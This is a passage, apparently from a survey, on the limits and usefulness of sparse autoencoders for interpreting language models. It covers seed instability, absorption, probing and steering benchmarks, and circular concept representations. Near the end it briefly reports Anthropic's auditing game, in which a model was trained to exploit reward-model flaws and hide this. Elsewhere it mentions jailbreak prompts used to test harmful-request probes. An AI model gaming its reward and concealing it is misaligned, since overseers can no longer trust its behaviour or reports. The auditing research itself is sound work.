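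They trained TopK SAEs on each version and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE. The language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, latents from the random versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained version.

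A random network can yield interpretable latents because it still passes on information about its input. If the word "bridge" always enters as the same vector, the random layers turn it into related activations each time, and a latent that is active only on "bridge" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spread across different tokens. In the random models, latents tended to be active on only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models their activity spread across more tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features.

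So the SAEs found different things in trained and random models, but the interpretability score did not reflect the difference. Heap and colleagues add that an SAE on a random network may correctly describe the little that such a network computes. They recommend routinely using random models for comparison and developing measures of how abstract a latent is.

Other comparisons found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues found a clear gap in interpretability scores between trained and random one-layer transformers. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts need not be rare, whereas words and the concepts tied to them often are. An SAE can therefore pick up much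 of the structure of language from the text alone.

### Different latents from different starting points

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

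Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairs to maximize the average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one MLP of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%. Unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its closest available match in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something unrelated.

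One explanation is that the model has many more features than either SAE has latents, and each SAE finds a different subset of them. Two dictionaries could then differ even if every latent in both were a true feature. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, and about 35% of latents appeared in only one. If each SAE had drawn its latents at random from one long list of equally easy-to-find features, and any two SAEs shared 42%, the chance that a latent would be missing from all eight other SAEs would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Either some features are much harder to find than others, or many latents are products of one training run.

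SAEs trained with the sparsity penalty described earlier were more stable than TopK SAEs, and previous studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty had found that over 90% of latents recurred. Longer training increased the overlap, while more latents or a larger *k* reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss function, which has many local optima, or solutions that no small adjustment can improve. They conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than the one list of features the model uses. However, stability doesn't establish whether a latent is correct, because the same error could appear in every SAE and a latent that appears in only some of them may still be right.

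### Splitting and absorption

The right latents also seem to depend on the size of the dictionary. A small SAE might have one latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra, geometry and statistics. Researchers call this feature splitting. The model may represent both the general subject and its branches, in which case splitting is not a fault, but it is unclear which dictionary to use.

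A more serious problem is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" along a direction s and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction t, both of length one. The word "short" always starts with S, so its activation is s + t. For simplicity, let the activation for every other word that starts with S be just s. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these activations perfectly:

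| | Directions of the two latents | Strengths on "snake" | Strengths on "short" | Sparsity penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | s and t | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| With absorption | s and (s + t)/√2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and √2 | about 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "short" latent has absorbed the direction for "starts with S". One active latent then replaces two, which lowers the penalty, so training favours this dictionary even though the first one matches the model's features. An ordinary encoder can produce these strengths exactly. The first latent needs the weights s − t, which give 1 for s and 0 for s + t.

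A researcher who looked at the first latent's strongest examples would probably label it "words starting with S", but that label would be wrong for "short". An SAE could fail in the same way on a property that matters for safety. If a latent seemed to detect false statements, but a common type of false statement had its own latent, the general latent could stay inactive on statements of that type. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as evidence that the information is absent.

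Absorption probably does not explain the differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose found no evidence of it in their SAEs, though they caution that the usual test was designed for the residual stream and may miss absorption in MLPs. They also note that absorption increases with longer training, but the overlap between seeds increased too.

### No single right dictionary

If larger SAEs only added features that smaller ones lacked, researchers could keep increasing the size until none were missing. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used two methods to test whether larger SAEs do only this. In the first, called stitching, they inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some latents improved the smaller SAEs' performance, so they must have captured information that the smaller SAEs lacked. Others could replace latents in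 the smaller SAEs that behaved similarly.

The second method trained an SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of another SAE. The meta-SAE often broke these directions down into combinations that matched latents from a smaller SAE. For example, a latent for Albert Einstein might be a sum of directions for scientists, Germany and fame. The latents of larger SAEs are thus not indivisible either.

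Leask and colleagues conclude that no SAE size gives a complete list of basic units, and recommend either looking for such units in another way or choosing the size that suits the task. The stitching result is hard to dispute. The meta-SAE result is less decisive about the model, because a meta-SAE, like an ordinary SAE, is trained to produce sparse sums. It shows that the "Einstein" direction can be described as a combination, but later layers might still use that direction as one unit.

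### The unexplained remainder

Even a large SAE leaves a reconstruction error, e = h − ĥ, where h is the activation and ĥ is the reconstruction. In the fully trained SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, this error accounted for about 15% of the variance. That percentage doesn't measure the share of features missing, because a feature can matter to the output while explaining very little variance, as Lampinen and colleagues' experiments showed.

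Joshua Engels and colleagues studied this remainder in 2024 and called it dark matter. They found that a linear function of the activation could predict about half of it, which would be unexpected if it were only noise. They also found that larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same texts as smaller ones. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer features that the SAE had yet to learn, so adding latents alone may not remove it. A remainder might persist if a concept lies along a curve, which a few straight directions can only approximate.

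The remainder also complicates interventions. Suppose a researcher raises a latent from 2 to 5 and gives the model the new reconstruction in place of the original activation. The output may change because of the latent or because e has disappeared. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this:

h′ = h + (5 − 2)d

Here d is the latent's direction. The edit keeps e and adds only the intended change. Researchers who trace circuits through latents can likewise include the remainder as a separate component. They can then measure how much of a behaviour depends on it, but they still can't say what it represents.

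### When recovery is possible

Sparse features can in principle be recovered even when they far outnumber the dimensions. According to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, if at most K of N features are active at once, an activation with roughly K log(N/K) dimensions can be enough to determine which features are active and how strongly. The features' directions must be suitable, and the exact number of dimensions depends on a constant factor. Ignoring that constant, 160 active features out of 73,728 would need about 980 dimensions, and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304.

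That result assumes one already knows the directions and can search for the best combination for each activation. An SAE has to learn the directions, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that this problem is known to be computationally hard and can have several solutions. An SAE also computes all its latents in one step, using one dot product and one threshold for each latent, instead of searching. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once, this kind of encoder can't always find the right strengths, even where a search could.

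The triangle of features A, B and C from *Toy Models of Superposition* shows why. If at most two features are active, each point in the plane corresponds to exactly one combination of feature activations, so a search would find it. An ideal latent for A would output 1 when A is active alone, with B, or with C. These cases give three points that don't lie on one line. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes a linear function plus a constant, and the only such function that equals 1 at all three points equals 1 everywhere. No choice of weights can produce the ideal latent, because it would also output 1 when only B is active, where it should output 0.

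O'Neill and Klindt suggest keeping the SAE's directions and either searching for their strengths separately for each activation or using an encoder with more layers. In artificial tests with 16 features in 8 dimensions, encoders with an extra layer found the known strengths more accurately than standard ones. On GPT-2, their more advanced encoders produced latents about as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE. A better encoder can measure strengths more accurately, but it doesn't correct wrong directions in the dictionary.

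In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derived an exact solution for what an SAE learns from features in superposition, and found that SAEs generally can't recover all the features unless these are extremely sparse. This fits the earlier observation that features in superposition interfere when they are active together. But Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the proof concerns an idealized SAE whose encoder and decoder use the same weights. Many SAEs learn the two separately, as the absorption example requires, so the result may not carry over exactly. It is also not known how sparse a language model's features are.

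### Repairs

Matryoshka SAEs, introduced by Bart Bussmann and colleagues, address absorption. They train several dictionaries of increasing size at once, each containing all the latents of the one before. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activations by itself. In the example with "short", suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "starts with S" but not for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 2 if the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 if it is active. Training the smallest dictionary therefore favors keeping the general latent active, which counteracts the gain in sparsity from absorption.

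On Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, a collection of tests for SAEs on language models, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of eight measures, including absorption and the editing test. They were slightly worse at reconstructing activations for a given number of active latents. Their advantages were clearest in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and may disappear in smaller ones.

Yet Matryoshka SAEs were among the three types that recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Their first test provides little evidence about the repair, because its features were independent and this kind of absorption requires a hierarchy. The data from *SynthSAEBench* do have hierarchies, and the Matryoshka SAEs' directions were the furthest from the true ones in that test. Reducing absorption in a language model evidently does not ensure that an SAE finds the right directions.

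Cui and colleagues instead propose weighting some parts of the reconstruction error more heavily than others, to favour the underlying features over their mixture in the activation. They report that this significantly improved interpretability and made latents more specific to single concepts. Partly random SAEs can also do well on these kinds of measures, so the improvement is only indirect evidence of better feature recovery.

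Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their three baselines alongside any new type of SAE, on the same data, and comparing them on each measure separately. They made this comparison on Gemma 2 2B for TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, but not for Matryoshka or weighted SAEs.

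## Do sparse autoencoders outperform simpler methods?

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check SAEs against, so they have tested SAEs on practical tasks instead. If an SAE has found the units that a model computes with, those units should help with problems that are hard to solve from raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that the task should be real and hard to fake, because researchers can improve a measure such as reconstruction error without understanding the network any better.

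### Probing with scarce or misleading data

SAEs might outperform simpler methods at probing, where researchers can train a probe to predict a label from an SAE's latents instead of from the model's activations. The SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't contain more information about the label than the activations do. With plenty of clean data, a probe trained on the activations should do at least as well.

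An SAE could still help when training data are scarce. Activations in Gemma 2 9B have 3,584 entries, and a linear probe has a weight for each. With only 20 training examples, such a probe can almost always separate "yes" from "no" perfectly, even if it relies on accidental differences between them. If the SAE had a latent for basketball players, a probe would need only that latent and a threshold, so it would be much less likely to rely on accidental differences.

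Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. The questions included whether a name belonged to a basketball player, whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and whether a sentence was grammatical. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared this with five baseline methods that used the raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

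The researchers trained every available probe on each dataset, kept the one that did best on validation data, and then measured its AUROC on test data. They chose this procedure because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best test score would have favoured the SAEs. They ran it with and without SAE probes among the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, and an SAE probe was selected for 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding an option can lower the score when a probe does best on the validation data by luck.

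They then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- They cut the number of training examples to as few as two.
- They varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on altered data for eight of the tasks, for example by translating the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance on average at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label noise. On the altered data, they often did worse than logistic regression. In a task that involved detecting the phrase "living room", a latent that seemed to represent mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text. This fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

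The choice of baseline also mattered. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. Using the highest value across all tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only one token. When the baselines could learn which tokens to use, SAE probes beat them on 8.7% of datasets.

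*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes its results as "substantially more negative" than those the same team published a few months earlier. It also warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer types of SAE reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, but across eight types published in 2023 and 2024, the improvement in probing was small and not statistically significant.

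### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released the Gemma Scope SAEs, published a similar result on a safety-related task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to detect whether a user was asking for something harmful. They tested the probes on new datasets and new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

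Probes on a few SAE latents coped less well with unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary linear probe did. The team had expected them to cope better, since they would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and above 0.999 on unfamiliar data. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

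The SAEs had also discarded relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the original SAEs' reconstructions, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the ordinary probe's on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so testing only on familiar data would have missed most of the loss.

Smith and colleagues could not tell why the latents did worse. The SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe had combined many weaker clues. This result, other groups' negative results and known faults such as absorption led the team to do less fundamental SAE research. They speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, but they kept SAEs as a tool and still expected them to help explore unexplained behaviour.

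Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs find a complete set of clear concepts. He said that even with a perfect SAE, a probe limited to a few latents might not generalize better to new data than an ordinary probe. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

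Another commenter pointed out that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that found the model's version would be worse at predicting the dataset's labels, but researchers would learn more about the model from it. The commenter suggested testing whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as whether it will refuse, which would more directly test whether they match the model's own features. The DeepMind experiment is stronger evidence about which tool to use for detecting harmful requests, and the linear probe clearly won at that task.

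### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Probes only read activations, but a good set of features should also help to control a model. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on both tasks, using two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had a language model write texts containing each concept. The detection test also included deliberately difficult negatives, which used a related word in a different sense.

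The supervised methods learned each concept from 144 labelled examples. The SAE method used no labelled examples, only the latent whose description matched the concept. In a variant, the researchers used the labelled examples to choose the latent that detected the concept best.

To test steering, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions for each concept and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for how well it followed the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

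score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, used half of the instructions to choose the best one, and measured its score on the other half.

These are some of the averages over the four layers:

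| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
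| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts, without the model's activations | 0.914 | not tested |

Difference-in-means finds a direction by subtracting one average activation from another, as in the earlier example with true and false statements. It beat the SAE on both tasks. Prompting was by far the best way to steer, which is unsurprising because the models were trained to follow instructions.

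Choosing the SAE latent with labelled examples, rather than by its description, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAE therefore often contained a better detector than the latent whose description matched the concept. However, a classifier that counted words scored almost as high, at 0.914, and the latents chosen with labelled examples were no better at steering. Linear probes had an even larger gap between the two tasks, as they were among the best methods for detection but worse than SAEs for steering.

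Wu and colleagues accept that the SAEs score poorly partly because Neuronpedia's descriptions often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a latent's description is wrong, the benchmark tests whether the latent can detect and produce something it never represented.

### Better labels and better latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether SAEs would steer better with more accurate labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag posts by topic. They measured the share of each post's tokens on which each latent was active and checked how well this share predicted each tag. They discarded rare tags and latents with little apparent influence on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs.

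Jørgensen and Hansen steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents at two layers and scored the answers by AxBench's method. Wu and colleagues had reported scores of about 0.6 for LoRA and 0.14 to 0.19 for SAEs on this model. With the tags from several forums, the SAEs now scored about as high as LoRA had, at least roughly three times the earlier SAE scores. Prompting still scored higher overall. The latents had mostly caught up with it on the rating for the presence of the concept, however, so the remaining gap must come largely from fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model.

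Better labels explain only part of the improvement. When they tested 100 random latents with Neuronpedia's descriptions, they got low scores like those in AxBench. The latents they had selected steered better than random ones even with Neuronpedia's descriptions, so selection helped too. They also list choosing a separate steering strength for each latent as a change from AxBench. But AxBench describes choosing the strength separately for each concept, so this probably explains little of the gain.

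The SAE and LoRA scores come from different sets of concepts, which weakens the comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only concepts for which they had found a well-matched latent, while LoRA was scored on AxBench's own list. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too. The experiment is good evidence that AxBench underrated the best latents in a dictionary. To show that SAEs match fine-tuning, researchers would have to run both on the same concepts.

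### Why the comparisons disagree

Mismatches like this one are common. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues examined several disagreements about whether SAEs are useful and found that the conflicting studies usually differed in more than one respect. For example, one group reported that classifiers built on SAE latents beat ordinary ones, which seems to conflict with the findings of Kantamneni and colleagues. But the group's SAE classifiers used the whole text, while its baselines used only the last token. Stronger baselines might remove the advantage, but the two studies also used different data and different ways of choosing latents, so Lamsiyah and colleagues do not treat the baselines as the full explanation.

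Negative results for SAEs can also depend on factors other than the method. On a benchmark for controlling which language a model answers in, difference-in-means scored 84.5 when applied to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents. But the first score came from layer 20 and the second from layer 25, so the layer could explain part of the gap. The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the method. In one study of sentiment classification with Gemma 2 2B, an SAE-based method improved the score by 37 points with one prompt template and by 3 with another.

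Lamsiyah and colleagues propose an experiment to separate the effects of the dictionary, the rule for choosing latents and the way the latents are applied. Researchers would test every combination of the three, and give ordinary probes and steering directions the same labels and amount of tuning as the SAE methods. Until someone does this, a low score for an SAE method could be due to any of the three.

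### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain the mixed record differently in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. SAEs did badly when researchers named a concept in advance and used the method to detect or produce it, but did well when the task was to find the relevant concepts. Examples include finding which concepts predict whether people click on a headline, or which concepts a model represents while it adds two numbers. A concept can be familiar, such as surprise, and still count as unknown if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the one that mattered.

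There is good reason to expect this pattern, because somebody has to think of a concept before training a probe for it, whereas an SAE supplies thousands of candidates, which a researcher can search for ones that predict an outcome. For example, SAEs learned latents from US Congress speeches for criticism of Congress's inaction, postal reform, and people named Katie or Kathryn. Few researchers would have thought to build a probe for those names, though that latent may not be useful.

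SAEs have also helped researchers find mistakes in their data. While preparing their harmful-intent experiment, Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this before training the final probes and doubted that they would have noticed it with linear probes alone. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, so using SAEs to find the problem contributed to the experiment's unfavorable result for SAEs.

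Kantamneni and colleagues found a sparse autoencoder latent that distinguished ChatGPT's writing from people's with an AUROC of 0.82. It responded mainly to punctuation, and the ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, another latent differed from many of the labels. When three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did.

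However, the same researchers showed that simpler methods could find both problems. When they ran a logistic regression classifier for ChatGPT's writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Logistic regression also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. But the SAE had already shown the researchers what to look for, so these checks don't establish that anyone would have noticed the problems without it.

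A better test would give people a model with an unknown property and see what each tool helps them find. Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind, called an auditing game, in 2025. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri and colleagues have since released a copy for other researchers to test their methods on.

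Marks, who helped run the game, later cited it as a case where SAEs had at first seemed to be the best technique, but a simpler one, semantic search, turned out to do well. Semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than by exact words. Marks concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. Only people with the training data can use this alternative, and outside auditors often lack it.

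Large comparisons support one half of Peng and colleagues' distinction, that SAEs rarely beat simpler methods on concepts researchers can already name and label. The evidence for the other half, that SAEs are especially good at discovery, is weaker. It consists mostly of individual successes, and when researchers have tried simple alternatives on the same problems, these have often worked too. In the discussion of the DeepMind results, one participant compared SAEs to clustering, which groups similar data without labels, and said it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than techniques that require fewer resources.

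Some uses fall between the two categories, because a researcher may know a concept but have no labelled examples that isolate it. Marks gives the example of a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on their gender. If the training data never separate gender from profession, nobody can train a clean probe for gender, but a researcher can still read descriptions of the latents the classifier uses and switch off those related to gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully, though deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. He thinks sparse autoencoders could still have an advantage on harder problems, where deleting a list of words would not be enough. Another participant doubted that such problems would arise often, since researchers could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

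Cost also affects the choice, because each new probe needs its own labels, while researchers can use a public SAE for many questions once somebody has paid to train it. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned probe when the target is known, and trying ordinary steering directions before training an SAE. They consider an SAE more attractive for exploring, or for comparing many questions using one set of latents.

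## Are concepts stored as single directions or as curved shapes?

Sparse autoencoder latents, linear probes and difference-in-means vectors each represent a concept as a single direction. This suits a property that varies in strength, such as anger. It suits the days of the week less well, because they form a cycle. If Monday to Sunday lay in order along one direction, Monday and Sunday would be the farthest apart, even though they are neighbours. On a circle, every day would be close to both of its neighbours. Researchers call a curve or surface along which a concept varies a concept manifold, and several groups have found such shapes in language models.

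### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined when a shape counts as one feature rather than several. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, while different breeds of dog might never occur together. A circle doesn't split in either way. Its coordinates, cos θ and sin θ for angle θ, aren't independent, because when one is 1 the other must be 0, and at most angles both are nonzero. Real activations meet such conditions only roughly, so Engels and colleagues measured how reducible features are.

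Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with SAEs. They expected an SAE to cover a circle with many latents that point in similar directions, so they grouped latents by direction and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, three of the groups showed weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the measures of irreducibility. They could not explain why they found so few other interpretable shapes.

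A circle might also be a by-product of which words occur together in the training data, so researchers tested whether models use it. They gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, even though it has the circles.

For the intervention, they fitted a linear map from the activation at "Monday" to a point on a circle:

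(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7))

Here a is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the angle encoded the day. The two coordinates were therefore nearly enough for the later layers to identify the day, but the experiment doesn't show how those layers calculate the answer.

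### How a model adds months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 into February. One might expect it to move six steps around the circle instead.

They used distributed alignment search to find where the model combines the month and the number of steps, and located this in the layer 18 MLP at the last token of the question. The circle of months was present at the word "August" in every layer they examined, but at the last token, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the two inputs.

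Patching gave more direct evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they copied in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a sum, the model gave the expected number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. On month questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the patch still produced the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases, which suggests that some of its mistakes came from converting the sum into a month.

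The numbers themselves have circular representations, though with different periods. On a circle of period T, the number n sits at the angle 2πn/T. A circle of period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a circle of period 10 gives the last digit, so 14 and 24 share a position on it. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, in groups that each compute the sum for one period. Using probes for these circles trained only on ordinary sums, they could also steer the answers about months and weekdays, but only after scaling the circles up tenfold, which suggests that other parts of the activation matter too.

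These findings are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed which day or month the model started from. The circle of months can represent the input month even if the model then adds in base 10. But a researcher who saw only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong algorithm.

### Covering a circle with straight directions

Suppose a concept varies around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, and an SAE has n latents whose directions are evenly spaced around it. If only one latent may be active at a time, the best choice is the one with the nearest direction. The worst case is a point halfway between two directions, at an angle of π/n from each. Its distance from the nearest direction is sin(π/n):

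| Number of latents | Worst error, as a share of the radius | Average share of variance missed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 18% |
| 8 | 0.38 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.3% |

The SAE explains 95% of the circle's variance with only eight latents. But a researcher who inspects the latents one at a time will see eight seemingly unrelated concepts, each active on a short arc.

If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing right, left, up and down can reconstruct the circle perfectly, because every point is a weighted sum of two neighbouring directions. But the sparsity penalty is then |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which averages 1.27 and reaches 1.41 midway between the axes, compared with 1 for a single latent pointing straight at the activation. Under the TopK rule, the second latent also takes a place that could have gone to another concept. Both effects favour dividing the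 circle into many small arcs when the SAE has enough latents. This is a form of feature splitting that does not require a hierarchy of general and specific concepts.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested what SAEs do with such shapes in practice. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds, and treat a single direction as the simplest manifold. An SAE captures a manifold if one small group of latents, S, reconstructs every point x on it to within a small error ε:

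‖x − Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, adding only over the latents i in S

The group may contain no more latents than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which is two for a circle and three for a sphere or a helix. This standard is demanding because an SAE's latents can't have negative strengths. Two latents can therefore represent only points in the wedge between their directions, so a circle centred on zero needs at least three.

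When an SAE doesn't capture a shape, its latents tile the shape, each active on one region. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, different regions have almost entirely different latents, as in the example with eight arcs. In dilution, the latents of different regions overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

The first experiment used artificial 128-dimensional activations, each combining four of 48 known shapes, which included circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips. TopK SAEs with 512 latents were trained on these activations, with between 3 and 25 latents active at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents and did worse with fewer or more. Even at four, the capture can't have been complete, because each activation contained four shapes and most shapes need two to four latents each. With many active latents,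 the SAEs diluted the shapes.

Researchers took activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that varied one concept, such as the temperature in "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside". The activations for weekdays formed a circle, those for years formed a helix, and those for colours formed a curved bowl on which hue and lightness varied. Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) describes a similar curve for the length of a line of text.

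Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on this layer and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each shape, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions in the shape, so the SAEs had diluted the shape across extra latents. In the case of calendar years, some latents were active every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the same work, gives the example of temperature. A latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat is active at the opposite end. Both labels are accurate, but a reader could not tell from either one that the model has a temperature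 scale.

The paper offers this as an explanation for several known faults of SAEs, including the finding that training runs with different random seeds give different latents. Two SAEs could correctly divide the same curve into different arcs. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the individual directions matched poorly, but the latents' joint activity along a given shape matched well. This result supports the explanation less than it seems to, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a curve accurately must preserve its shape.

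If the latents of a curve are scattered through the dictionary, researchers need a way to find the ones that belong together. Bhalla and colleagues borrowed the Ising model from physics, which describes how neighbouring magnets influence each other. They set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't, and fitted

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often a latent is active overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents. Latents that jointly capture a shape have positive links, while those that shatter it have strongly negative links because two of them are almost never active together. The method recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a shape for how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

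In a small test with three shapes and three latents per shape, these links separated the shapes clearly, but similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used, did not. Bhalla and colleagues call the procedure a workaround and want methods that look for shapes from the start.

### Each autoencoder design assumes a shape

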